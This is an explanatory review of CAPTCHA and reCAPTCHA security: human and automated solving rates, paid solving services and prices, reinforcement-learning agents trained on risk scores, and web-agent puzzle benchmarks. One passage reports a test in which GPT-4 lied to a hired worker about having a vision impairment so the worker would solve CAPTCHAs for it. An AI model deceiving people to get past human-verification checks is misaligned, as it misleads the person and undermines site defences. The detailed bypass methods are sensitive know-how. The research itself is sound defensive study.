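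An earlier experiment by Searles and other colleagues, also from 2023, tested 1,400 paid online workers. Searles and colleagues set its results beside those of their students and of published attacks:

| Solver | Time per picture grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students using a real account system | 10.3 seconds | 93% |
| Paid online workers | 14 to 26 seconds | 71% to 81% |
| Program, 2016 | 19.2 seconds | 71% |
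| Program, 2020 | 17.5 seconds | 85% |

The 2020 program was more accurate than the paid workers and about as fast, but slower and less accurate than the students, so the comparison depends on which group better represents the public. The students were young, used to computers and mostly on the campus network, and the site used reCAPTCHA's easiest setting. The workers were solving puzzles for a study, some of them on a mock sign-up page. The programs also faced different puzzles from either group. The figures support the modest conclusion that by 2020 a program's speed and accuracy on the grid fell within the human range. A site that tightened its marking or time limit enough to stop such a program would also have turned away many of its visitors.

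Among first-year students, 38% of sessions were slow enough to count as picture grids, compared with less than 13% among final-year students. In a follow-up survey of 108 participants, about 40% of those asked about the grid found it annoying or very annoying, compared with less than 10% for the checkbox.

Searles and colleagues estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion in wages. The estimate combines two periods:

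| Period | Puzzles per day | Seconds per puzzle | Hours | Value at $7.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text, 5 years | 100 million | 9.8 | 497 million | $3.7 billion |
| reCAPTCHA v2, 9 years | 100 million | 3.53 | 322 million | $2.4 billion |

The daily volume comes from a 2010 Google page, and the calculation holds it constant for 14 years. The researchers regard it as a cautious minimum because use of the service has probably grown. Sivakorn and colleagues cite reports of more than 200 million puzzles a day, which would double the total. The time per puzzle in the second period comes from the Irvine students, who were unusually quick. If the calculation used the paid workers' times and still assumed that a grid appeared in a fifth of sessions, the total for that period would be 1.5 to 2.6 times as high.

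Other assumptions push the estimate up. It assumes that ordinary visitors answered every puzzle, although programs and paid solvers answered some. It also assumes that people could otherwise have earned the US minimum wage during the few seconds each puzzle took. The total is best read as a rough indication that the puzzles took people hundreds of millions of hours.

The paper also concludes that reCAPTCHA v2 offers no real security and that its true purpose is to collect labels and tracking data. The estimate of lost time cannot support a claim about Google's motives. The published attacks show that a capable program can pass the grid, but they do not measure how many less capable programs it still stops.

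## Services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs

A program can pass a CAPTCHA without being able to read it. It copies the puzzle, sends it to a person, and submits the person's answer. The website receives a human's answer, but a program then opens the account or posts the comment. Such a program passes about as often as an ordinary visitor, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 even without any progress in AI.

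The 2003 argument that either outcome is a gain does not cover paid solving, where the website's test fails but nobody has solved a hard AI problem. The formal definitions do not cover it either, because they limit only what a program can do on its own.

Some attackers tricked people into solving CAPTCHAs for free. The owner of a popular website could show its visitors puzzles copied from another site. Koobface, a network of infected computers, showed the computers' users CAPTCHAs disguised as a Microsoft maintenance task. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) thought that such tricks played only a small part because people would soon tire of them. Most of the trade went through solving services, businesses that return CAPTCHA answers for a fee.

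### Buying and selling answers in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade as both customers and workers. As customers, they sent a puzzle every five minutes to each of eight services, for up to 133 days. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. They had no answer key, so they counted the services' most common answer as correct. This method failed on roughly 8% of the about 1,000 images they checked by hand.

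They also opened worker accounts on two job sites that supplied answers to the services. They did not want to solve puzzles for attackers themselves, so they bought each answer from the service that had sent the puzzle and submitted it back. The puzzles they received showed what attackers were targeting. Of almost 54,000 puzzles, Microsoft's were the most common on both sites.

Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds, which was fast enough for most websites. Seven of the eight services were right about 86% to 90% of the time, and the other about 80%. Paying more brought little extra quality. The $20 service had a median time of 9.4 seconds, while a service with a base price of $1 took 9.6 seconds when the researchers bid $2 for priority.

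That cheaper service, Antigate, solved up to 41 puzzles per second without reaching its limit. If each puzzle occupied a worker for 10 to 13 seconds, at least 400 to 500 people were working at once. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve around a million puzzles a day.

To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made puzzles that only some of them could read. One kind spelled out three digits in one of 21 languages and asked for the numerals. Workers solved 39% of these in English and about 35% in Chinese, but only 14% in Spanish and 9% in Russian. Another kind asked for the current time, and 78% of the 1,583 usable replies matched the time zone that covers China.

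Competition among these workers drove down their pay. Job advertisements offered as much as $10 per thousand answers in 2007, about $1 by mid-2009 and often $0.75 in 2010. In December 2009 the 100 highest earners on one job site averaged $106 a month. A month later, after the site cut its bonuses, they averaged $47. The researchers compared these earnings to those of low-paid textile workers in Asia.

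The workforce also adapted quickly to new puzzles. Microsoft began using Asirra, its cat-and-dog puzzle, on one of its websites in December 2009. Less than six weeks later, a service called DeCaptcher was selling Asirra answers for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. The service solved 46.5% of the researchers' Asirra puzzles, more than four times the pass rate of Golle's program.

### Why software lost to cheap labour

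At that time, human solvers were replacing software. In 2008, Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on internet forums, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. The packages' developers changed their CAPTCHAs, and in August 2009 Xrumer's developer added support for two services that used human solvers. Another program solved 18% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles in late 2009, but reCAPTCHA had changed them again by late January 2010. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automatic solving and found it "a big waste of time".

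Motoyama and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If a new solver costs $10,000 to develop and labour costs $0.50 per thousand answers, the solver has to produce 20 million correct answers before it becomes cheaper than labour. With a 30% pass rate, that takes more than 65 million attempts, and the CAPTCHA's designers may change the puzzle long before then.

The cost comparison behind Chellapilla and Simard's 0.01% limit leaves out the cost of developing an automated solver and the risk of detection. Many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven failed attempts, and a solver that failed often could lower a site's overall pass rate enough to alert its operator. Paid workers fail about as often as other people, so their failure rate does not reveal them.

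The researchers also point out that CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles in computer security. A spammer or virus writer normally only has to produce a new variant, while the defender has the harder job of recognising it. With a CAPTCHA, the defender produces the variants and the attacker has to recognise them. This gave websites an advantage over software but not over people, who can usually read a new puzzle immediately.

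### A CAPTCHA as a cost

Motoyama and colleagues conclude that CAPTCHAs work by imposing a cost on attackers. In 2010, CAPTCHAs still served their original purpose of distinguishing people from programs, because no general automatic solver existed. But anyone could automate access on a large scale by buying answers at $1,000 per million. That price excluded attackers who would earn less than the answers cost.

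If each attempt costs c and the site accepts a share p of attempts, an accepted attempt costs c / p on average. The attack is profitable while c / p is less than the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. At $1 per thousand answers, c is a tenth of a cent. With a pass rate of 88%, an accepted attempt costs about 0.114 cents, or $1.14 for a thousand new accounts. Services often waived the fee for wrong answers, which brings the figure closer to $1.

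Whether $1.14 per thousand accounts is too much depends on what the accounts earn. Motoyama and colleagues cite an estimate that a spam email advertising medicines brings in about $0.00001, so an account has to send about 114 messages to cover the cost of its CAPTCHA. The spammer loses money if the email provider closes the account after 50 messages, but brings in almost nine times the cost of the CAPTCHA if the provider closes it after 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because the revenue estimate comes from a single study of a different method of sending spam.

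Retries also help the attacker. A solver with pass rate p succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% pass rate and five permitted attempts, this probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The attacker needs ten answers on average for each success, whether a session allows one attempt or five. Retries reduce the number of sessions needed, and therefore the other resources used, such as internet addresses that the site has not blocked. The attacker uses an average of ten addresses per success if each address allows one attempt, but only about 2.4 if each allows five.

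The retry formula assumes that failures are independent, although a solver may keep failing on the same kind of puzzle. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the formula's predictions with the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on nine difficult puzzle types. The formula predicted an average success rate of 21.0% within three attempts, and GPT-5 achieved 24.4%. GPT-5 had access to its earlier failures, which may have helped, but the difference could also be due to chance because there were only five trials per puzzle type.

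A site can combine a CAPTCHA with a more expensive check. In 2010 Google asked for confirmation by text message when, for example, several sign-ups came from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price. Such checks also burden ordinary visitors, so the researchers recommend using them only once an attacker would begin to make a profit.

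Attackers can now pay to pass this check too, because vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell text-message confirmations for fake accounts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. Even the Russian price is 80 times that of a CAPTCHA answer at $1 per thousand. Vendors also differed in reliability, with fake American Facebook accounts passing the check 21% of the time through one large vendor and over 90% of the time through another.

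### Software replaces the workers

Two of the conditions that favoured labour in 2010 have changed. Popular websites tended to design their own CAPTCHAs then, so a solver written for one didn't work on the others. Many sites now use puzzles from a few suppliers, such as Google and hCaptcha, so a solver for one supplier's puzzle has far more customers. Solvers are also cheaper to develop. The program in *Robot Visions* passed reCAPTCHA's picture grid using free models that needed no training on reCAPTCHA's pictures. If development cost $500 instead of $10,000, the solver in the 2010 calculation would break even after one million correct answers instead of 20 million.

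By 2021, software could compete with the services on accuracy. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) describes a test in which researchers sent 500 reCAPTCHA puzzles to each of five human services. Their program had a higher success rate than two of the services and a slightly lower one than the other three. It was also more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest service.

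Two years later, software was on sale alongside human labour. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Your Website?*, compared four services that advertised human workers with CapSolver, which advertised that it used only AI. CapSolver was the cheapest for every kind of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Human services, price per 1,000 | CapSolver, price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | $0.60 to $1.39 | $0.40 |
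| reCAPTCHA v2 | $0.95 to $2.99 | $0.80 |
| hCaptcha | $1.79 to $2.99 | $0.60 |
| FunCaptcha | $2.50 to $3.99 | $2.00 |

Jin and colleagues sent each service a puzzle every five minutes for a day. CapSolver solved most types more than 80% of the time and was usually the fastest and most consistent, which convinced the researchers that its advertising was true. Its prices support that conclusion, because the human service 2Captcha paid its workers $1 per thousand image puzzles, more than CapSolver charged customers for reCAPTCHA or hCaptcha.

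People were still being paid to solve CAPTCHAs in 2023. CapSolver failed every FunCaptcha puzzle, a type that can require spatial reasoning, while two of the human services could solve them. AntiCaptcha, another human service, had fewer workers during the night in south-east Asia on the one day that the researchers tracked it, which suggests that people there were doing much of the work. But pay for the easiest puzzles had fallen further, with 2Captcha paying $0.26 per thousand text puzzles, about half the lowest rate of 2010.

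General-purpose AI models cost more than human workers. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could solve the easier image puzzles for less than 10 cents each, including failed attempts. They estimated the price of a human answer at 0.5 to 2 cents, and the services that Jin and colleagues tested charged less than half a cent. At those prices, the workers competed mainly with specialised software, although a general model can handle a new kind of puzzle without anyone having to develop software for it.

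AI systems have also been both workers and customers in this market. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, registered an AI agent as a worker at 2Captcha to test it on puzzles it had not seen. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes a test, first made public in 2023, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a person through an errands website to open a 2Captcha account. After a hint from a researcher, GPT-4 asked the same person to solve two CAPTCHAs, claiming to have a vision impairment. The second puzzle expired before the model could submit the answer.

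### Seven services in 2026

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven solving services on login pages that they built and kept online for over eight months. They ran 100 trials of each service on each CAPTCHA it supported. They counted a trial as a success only if the CAPTCHA's supplier accepted the result, so they did not have to rely on the services' own reports.

Every service passed both versions of reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials. The services differed more on hCaptcha's hard setting and on reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and gives each visit a risk score:

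| Service | Price per 1,000 | Time on reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox | Success on hard hCaptcha | Success on reCAPTCHA v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Captcha | $1.45 to $2.99 | 11 seconds | 58% | 26% |
| Anti-Captcha | $2.00 to $5.00 | 51 seconds | Not offered | 30% |
| AZCaptcha | $0.10 to $1.00 | 132 seconds | Not offered | 0% |
| BestCaptchaSolver | $1.80 to $3.00 | 60 seconds | Not offered | 63% |
| CapMonster | $0.60 to $1.30 | 8 seconds | Not offered | 0% |
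| Capsolver | $1.00 to $3.00 | 11 seconds | Not offered | 0% |
| ImageTyperz | $1.80 to $2.10 | 49 seconds | 100% | 41% |

Ousat and colleagues regard solving times below about ten seconds as a sign of software. Longer times could mean human workers, or software operating a real browser. 2Captcha took only 11 seconds, yet in 2023 it still advertised human workers, and image puzzles normally took the services 20 to 40 seconds. It has probably automated at least its reCAPTCHA work, though timing alone cannot prove this. It took over 100 seconds on hard hCaptcha puzzles, which is consistent with people still solving them.

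A customer can choose the best service for each CAPTCHA, so the average success rate across services understates the threat. ImageTyperz passed hard hCaptcha every time for at most $2.10 per thousand, so 2Captcha's 58% success rate doesn't matter to an attacker who knows which service to use.

The services' average success rate on reCAPTCHA v3 was only 23%, because the risk score depends on the visitor's browser session, which a service cannot easily supply from elsewhere. But BestCaptchaSolver reached 63%. Even at the top of its price range, $3.00 per thousand attempts, each accepted attempt would cost just under half a cent. These results are for Google's default threshold of 0.5. A site could reject more of the services' attempts by raising the threshold, at the risk of turning away more of its own visitors.

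## Risk scores and the agents trained to raise them

A site that uses risk scores receives a number for each visit instead of marking an answer. The number is based on signals such as the visitor's browser, account and mouse movements. reCAPTCHA v3 works this way, and most solving services did poorly on it, but a score also gives attackers a number to improve. Two groups of researchers used reinforcement learning against reCAPTCHA v3. One group used the score itself as the reward, so its study is the closest CAPTCHA equivalent of AI training.

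### From a checkbox to a score

In December 2014 Google began to let many visitors skip the reCAPTCHA puzzle. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, explained that distorted text alone was no longer a dependable test because Google's own software could read it. Visitors ticked a box marked "I'm not a robot", and had to solve a puzzle only if Google's background analysis left doubt about whether they were human. The analysis, which Google had developed the year before, covered a visitor's behaviour before, during and after the click. In 2017 Google introduced a version without the box.

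reCAPTCHA v3 followed in October 2018 and never shows a puzzle. Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, reported that about half of v2's users were already passing with a single click. The new version gives each visit a score from 0 to 1 and leaves the decision to the website. An operator can admit everyone above a threshold and ask the rest for further proof, such as phone verification. The operator can also combine the score with information that Google lacks, such as a customer's past transactions.

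Google's guide for website developers, *reCAPTCHA v3*, defines a score of 1.0 as "very likely a good interaction" and 0.0 as "very likely a bot". These are not exact opposites, because a login by a person using a stolen password fits neither description. The score therefore combines whether the visitor is human, which CAPTCHAs were designed to test, with whether the visitor means harm.

The default threshold is 0.5. Operators can change it after watching their own traffic, but a small change may have no effect. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, the scale has 11 levels, but a site receives only scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 until its owner adds a billing account, which triggers a security review. With only those four scores, thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all admit the same visitors.

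Scoring is now more common than puzzles. Ousat and colleagues checked the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 of them. About 67% of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, compared with 25% for v2. The true totals are higher, because many sites put these services only on pages such as the login form. Google has since merged both versions into Google Cloud Fraud Defense, but the verification process that Ousat and colleagues studied remains in place.

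### What outsiders know about the signals

Google has not published the formula behind the score, but its documentation gives some clues by listing the reasons that certain customers receive with it. These are behaviour that matches an automated program, an illegitimate environment, unusually heavy traffic from one source, unusual patterns of use, and too little traffic on the site for a good analysis. Shet said that a visitor's mouse movements just before clicking the box can distinguish a person from a program, according to Sophos' *Invisible reCAPTCHA means no more clicking on kitten pictures* (2017).

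Two outside security researchers quoted in *Google's New ReCAPTCHA Has a Dark Side* concluded that the service checks whether the browser already holds a Google cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in. A published decoded version of the program that reCAPTCHA v2 runs in the visitor's browser also revealed some of the data it collected.

Stanislowski, in *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI*, divides the signals into two groups. Static features, such as cookies, browser type and IP address, are set before the visitor does anything. Dynamic features include mouse movements, typing speed and the delays between actions. Earlier research on v2 suggested that static features counted for more. A visitor with a trusted browser could behave rather like a program without much penalty, while one who blocked cookies had to compensate through behaviour.

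The score also depends on the website. reCAPTCHA v3 learns from each site's traffic, and Google warns that scores in the first seven days may differ from later ones. Liu recommends installing reCAPTCHA on several pages so that Google can compare a visitor's activity across them.

When v3 appeared, Sophos said that Google had not explained how it calculated the score, presumably to make it harder to manipulate. A test that depends on this kind of secrecy fails the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA. Secrecy still has some practical value, because attackers have to experiment to find out what raises the score. They also cannot see their score on someone else's website, because Google sends it to the site's server and the visitor sees only how the site responds.

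This protection has a gap, because Google has to give the score to website operators, and an attacker can be one. Anyone who runs a site with reCAPTCHA v3 can send programs to it and see how each one scores. That is enough for reinforcement learning, which can use the scores as rewards to improve a policy without any information about how Google computes them.

### A policy for moving the mouse

*Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (Akrout, Feriani and Akrout, 2019) treats the web page as a grid. The state is the mouse's position, and the policy moves the mouse up, down, left or right. Each attempt starts at a random position and ends when the mouse reaches the reCAPTCHA button or time runs out. reCAPTCHA then returns a score, which the researchers describe as the reward.

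The policy is a small neural network that gives each of the four moves a probability. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a standard learning rule. For the move at step t, the rule adds up the rewards that follow, giving less weight to later ones:

R_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

It then adjusts the network's weights in the direction R_t × ∇log π(a_t | s_t), where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the move it made, and ∇log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. Moves that lead to large rewards therefore become more frequent.

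Akrout and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If the only reward is a score of 0.9 at the end, a move made 50 steps earlier receives credit for 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54, and one made 200 steps earlier receives about 0.12. The rule therefore favours short routes to the button.

On a grid of 100 by 100 positions, 97.4% of 1,000 runs scored 0.9, which the researchers counted as a success. Most of the others scored 0.1. Only about one run in 1,000 scored 0.7, so a site that raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have stopped almost none of the runs that passed at 0.5.

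A larger screen would have required much more training, because a 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million positions instead of 10,000. The researchers avoided this by dividing the large grid into smaller squares and applying the same policy to one square after another. The success rate was 96.7%.

The 97.4% figure is weaker evidence about reward sources than it appears. Akrout and colleagues describe the score as the reward, but they trained the policy on a simulated grid and then applied it to pages with reCAPTCHA. They do not specify the reward used in the simulation. If it was a reward for reaching the button, the policy learned an efficient route and could not have learned which movements Google considers human. The experiment also lacks a comparison with an untrained program that moves the mouse in a straight line, so it cannot show how much the training contributed.

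The way the mouse moved did make some difference. When the researchers made it jump 10 pixels at a time instead of one, reCAPTCHA identified the program as a bot in more than 20% of runs. They suggest that large jumps looked unnatural.

The score also depended on the browser. With standard browser-automation software, it was always low, even when a person was using the browser. Connecting through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's internet address, led to scores of about 0.3. Signing in to a Google account raised the score. The researchers obtained their main result in a browser without automation software, Tor or a signed-in Google account. A program could therefore pass while a person using a different browser failed.

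### The score as the reward

In *Captcha me if you can*, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues (2022) trained their agents directly on the score. According to Stanislowski, they wanted to find out whether behaviour alone could get reCAPTCHA v3 to accept a program that it had initially rated as suspicious. The agents could not observe what the service measured or how it weighed the evidence. They tried different behaviour, received a score, and adjusted their policies accordingly. Training took months of real interaction with the service.

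The scores were an awkward reward because they took only four values, and v2's decoded program suggested that Google might be adding random variation. A slight improvement in behaviour might therefore leave the score unchanged, or even coincide with a lower one. Neither problem prevents learning, because training averages over many visits. An agent that scores 0.3 on half its visits and 0.7 on the other half averages 0.5. If a small change raises the share of 0.7 scores to 55%, the average rises to 0.52, although no single score reveals the improvement. Coarse and noisy scores mainly increase the number of visits an attacker needs.

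The researchers built three agents with increasing control over their behaviour. The first moved the mouse in straight segments. The second could follow curves and vary its timing, and the third could also type and scroll. They used three websites:

| Website | Traffic | What the researchers could see | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Their own test site | Scores | Training and testing the first agent, training the second |
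| B | Hundreds of requests a day | Scores, with the owner's consent | Testing the second agent, training the third |
| C | Thousands of requests a day | Only whether the site blocked the agent | Testing the third agent |

On website B, the third agent's average score rose from about 0.45 to about 0.65 as it learned. The second agent was no longer learning, and its scores fell over time. Stanislowski thinks reCAPTCHA had probably recognised the second agent's repetitive behaviour. If so, the detector was adapting to that agent's fixed policy, while the third agent was able to adapt to the detector. The comparison is not conclusive, because the third agent also had more ways to vary its behaviour.

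A simple program that did not learn averaged more than 0.5 on the same site. The trained agent's final lead was therefore at most about 0.15, which is less than it improved during training.

Website C provided a stricter test, because the agent had never trained there and received no scores. The researchers separated visits that began with a high score from those that began with a low one:

| Initial score | Simple program admitted | Trained agent admitted | Highest possible likelihood ratio for the trained agent |
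|---|---|---|---|
| High | 84.3% | 99.6% | 1.004 |
| Low | 20.8% | 70.1% | 1.43 |

The last column assumes that the site admitted every human visitor, so the real ratios were probably lower. Even for visits that started badly, admission was at best weak evidence that the visitor was not the trained agent.

Training helped most when the initial score was low, raising the share of admitted visits by 49 percentage points. But starting with a high score instead of a low one had a larger effect, raising the simple program's success rate by about 64 points without any training. That program did better with a high initial score than the trained agent did with a low one. The often-quoted success rate of 99.6% therefore reflects both good training and a high initial score.

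In AI training terms, the risk score was a proxy reward, and the true objective was for the visitor to be a legitimate user. The agent could not become one, however well it behaved, so its entire gain in score was an exploit. A language model, by contrast, can raise its reward by giving better answers, and overoptimisation of a reward model usually comes after some real improvement.

Programs can also learn to imitate human movement without using a detector's scores. *Attacking Slide Puzzle CAPTCHAs Based on Time and Space Generative Adversarial Networks* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on recordings of people dragging a puzzle piece into place. The program had a success rate above 90% on six popular puzzles that check this movement.

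### The same agents in different browsers

The two reinforcement-learning studies concentrated on behaviour, but both found that the browser also mattered. To separate the effects of behaviour and browser, Ousat and colleagues kept the program the same and changed only the browser. They tested four web agents, AI models that operate a browser by reading pages, clicking and typing. Each agent ran in four browser set-ups, which ranged from its own automated browser to an ordinary one with an established Google account and a history of normal use. In each set-up, each agent made 20 attempts to log in to a test site.

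For reCAPTCHA v3, the results varied with the account and its history. All four agents failed every attempt in the first three set-ups, scoring 0.1, even in an ordinary browser with a newly created Google account. In the fourth set-up, each agent succeeded in 18 to 20 attempts, with scores between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures happened because an agent did not finish logging in, not because reCAPTCHA rejected it.

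One of the four agents clicked without moving the mouse, and reCAPTCHA v3 still accepted it once the browser had an established account. Human-like movement was therefore unnecessary in that set-up, and a high success rate alone is not enough to conclude that a program has learned to behave like a person.

The choice of AI model made no difference to the score either. In a second experiment, the researchers tested two of the agents with four language models, running each combination 100 times in the trusted browser. The combinations logged in successfully on 55% to 99% of attempts. Every completed attempt scored at least 0.9, so the weaker combinations failed at the website's ordinary forms rather than its defences.

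These results seem hard to reconcile with the earlier studies. Akrout and colleagues scored 0.9 without a Google account, and the agent of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues usually got through after a low initial score. Google may have changed the scoring since then. The experiment shows that an attacker with an established account may not need to train an agent to raise its score. It leaves open whether a trained agent would still fail without such an account, because the 2026 agents had not been trained to raise their scores.

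The account might also have mattered more on the test pages than it would elsewhere. Ordinary visitors used those pages only several times a week, whereas websites B and C received hundreds or thousands of requests a day. reCAPTCHA v3 learns what normal behaviour looks like from a site's own traffic, and Google lists too little traffic as a reason for low confidence. On a quiet site, it may have to rely more on information it already has about the visitor's browser.

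The trusted browser also combined several factors, including the account, its cookies and its browsing history. Ousat and colleagues did not test these separately, so they attribute the effect to the established account and its accumulated data as a whole. They used only desktop Chrome, and the pattern may differ in other browsers or on phones.

Other defences used different signals. The invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 accepted two of the agents in the trusted browser but still rejected the other two. Decisions by Turnstile, a service from the internet company Cloudflare, depended little on the account and more on whether the browser was genuine and how the agent produced its clicks and keystrokes. Detectors therefore do not all measure the same property when they test for "looking human", and success against one service is weak evidence of success against another.

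### Why ordinary trust can be acquired

Most people get an account with an established history just by using email, maps or online video. The account is a convenient signal because a site can check it without interrupting the visitor. But attackers can also obtain what millions of people get through ordinary use. Ousat and colleagues regard this as a basic tension in background scoring. A rarer signal would be harder for attackers to acquire, but more legitimate visitors would lack it.

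An account also differs from a puzzle answer because an attacker can reuse it. An attacker who uses a solving service pays for every puzzle, while one with a trusted account pays mainly at the start. If the account costs F and gets n visits accepted before Google stops trusting it, each accepted visit costs F / n plus the cost of running the agent.

A $10 account that worked for 20 visits would cost 50 cents per visit, about a hundred times as much as buying an accepted reCAPTCHA v3 result from the most successful service. At 10,000 visits, the cost would fall to a tenth of a cent per visit, making the account cheaper than the service. The website's protection therefore depends heavily on how soon Google notices a misused account.

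Ousat and colleagues reused the trusted browser for hundreds of attempts and found no measurable extra cost from reCAPTCHA v3. This supports their conclusion that trust can be reused, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could reuse it. Someone trying to open a million accounts would produce far more traffic, and heavy traffic from one source is one of the warning signs Google lists. The attacker might then need many trusted accounts instead of one.

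Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. In the longer experiment, the agents scored between 0.9 and 1.0, as high as genuine users, so a stricter site would start rejecting ordinary visitors before it rejected the agents. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a particular device or account so that an attacker cannot transfer it. This raises the separate question of how visitors can prove where they come from.

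### The cost in privacy and rejected visitors

A puzzle can work with very little information about the visitor, but a risk score becomes more accurate as the service collects more. Google advises sites to install reCAPTCHA v3 on several pages, which lets it observe more of what a visitor does. Google says it uses the data only to operate and secure reCAPTCHA, and Google Cloud specifically rules out using it for personalised advertising. Even with these limits on use, the visitor's browser still has to send the data.

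France's data protection authority, CNIL, has penalised companies for using reCAPTCHA on their websites without visitors' consent. In December 2023 it fined the payment company NS Cards France €105,000 for several breaches, according to CNIL's *Electronic payment*. One was using reCAPTCHA to collect information about visitors' devices and software and send it to Google without telling the visitors or obtaining their consent. This potentially affected 700,000 account holders. CNIL had already made the same criticism of the scooter-rental company Cityscoot, which it fined €125,000 for this and other breaches, according to CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters*.

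People who try to avoid tracking can receive a lower score as a result. Blocking cookies, browsing in private mode or hiding an IP address removes some of the evidence that would count in a visitor's favour, so many privacy-conscious people resemble the programs that the service is trying to stop.

reCAPTCHA probably gives lower scores to people who use Tor for privacy. When Akrout and colleagues connected their program through Tor, it scored about 0.3, below the default threshold. They suggest that reCAPTCHA may check whether an internet address belongs to the Tor network, which would lower scores for people as well as programs.

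Each site decides how to treat visitors with low scores, and Google advises against blocking them outright. A site can instead ask for a second proof of identity at login, for example, or hold a suspicious comment for a moderator. This gives legitimate visitors another chance, but brings back some of the inconvenience that scoring was meant to remove.

Someone who misread a distorted word could try another, but a site that simply rejects low scores gives visitors no second attempt, and they may not even know that a test took place. The operator may not notice that a customer was wrongly rejected, because rejected customers and rejected programs both appear in the records as low scores. Google lets operators report wrong scores so that it can adjust the system for their site, but they first have to find out which rejected visitors were genuine.

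## Web agents and the puzzles designed to stop them

A site that distrusts a visitor's risk score can still show the visitor a puzzle. Web agents are now among the programs that attempt these puzzles, and they can try kinds that nobody has built a solver for. The agent takes a screenshot, reads the instructions, chooses a click, drag or keystroke, and looks at the result before choosing the next one. The same agent can add up dice on one site and assemble a jigsaw on another.

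This makes redesigning a puzzle a weaker defense against software than it used to be, but only if the agent is good enough at the new puzzle. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks to test whether agents are good enough.

### Open CaptchaWorld and its successor

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, including jigsaws, sliders, counting tasks and icons to click in a given order. It leaves out distorted text and simple picture recognition because dedicated programs could already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%.

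Each agent attempted every puzzle type once, so o3's score probably means eight successes in 20 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 20% to 60%. Even the top of that range is far below the human rate. The ranking of the weaker agents is unreliable, because a single puzzle changes an agent's score by five percentage points.

The o3 agent was also expensive, costing $66.40 to test. Even if that covered all 225 puzzles, it comes to about 30 cents per attempt and 74 cents per success. Solving services were then selling human answers for less than half a cent each.

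Luo and colleagues suspected that models overcomplicate the puzzles. They asked people to list the steps needed to solve each puzzle, and the average was 2.94 steps. For a puzzle with four icons to click in order, a person counted three steps, while o3 counted five because it listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. This is weak evidence about why agents fail, since it compares descriptions of the task rather than attempts at it.

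The benchmark was meant to help agents improve. Luo and colleagues argued that agents would have to solve CAPTCHAs on their own before anyone could rely on them for everyday web tasks. In February 2026 an overlapping team addressed the opposite problem, how to keep agents out, in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 100% of "Select Animal" puzzles, an existing type. Leading models also solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line. The team cited two 2025 benchmarks, MCA-Bench and COGNITION, as further evidence that general models could follow a logic puzzle's instructions and solve it.

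These scores are for individual puzzle types, so they are not directly comparable with o3's average over 20 types. But they show that some puzzles requiring both reasoning and recognition no longer stopped the strongest agents.

In a recorded attempt at the Bingo puzzle, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 described the grid in text from a screenshot, searched for a swap that would complete a line, clicked the two cells and submitted. A grid of nine cells allows only 36 swaps, so the agent can check them all before clicking. Liu and colleagues concluded that any puzzle that can be solved by a short search like this is vulnerable once a model can read the page accurately.

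### Puzzles chosen for what agents do badly

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for tasks on which people still had a large lead, instead of making the old puzzles harder. They designed 27 families of puzzle, each with its own rules, around five weaknesses of current agents:

| What the puzzle requires | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding how a scene is arranged | Find the mirror images that do not match an object |
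| Combining information over time | Read text that is visible only through motion |
| Exact counting | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Keeping track of intermediate results | Choose the cube that a flat pattern folds into |
| Acting precisely on a decision | Drag jigsaw pieces into place |

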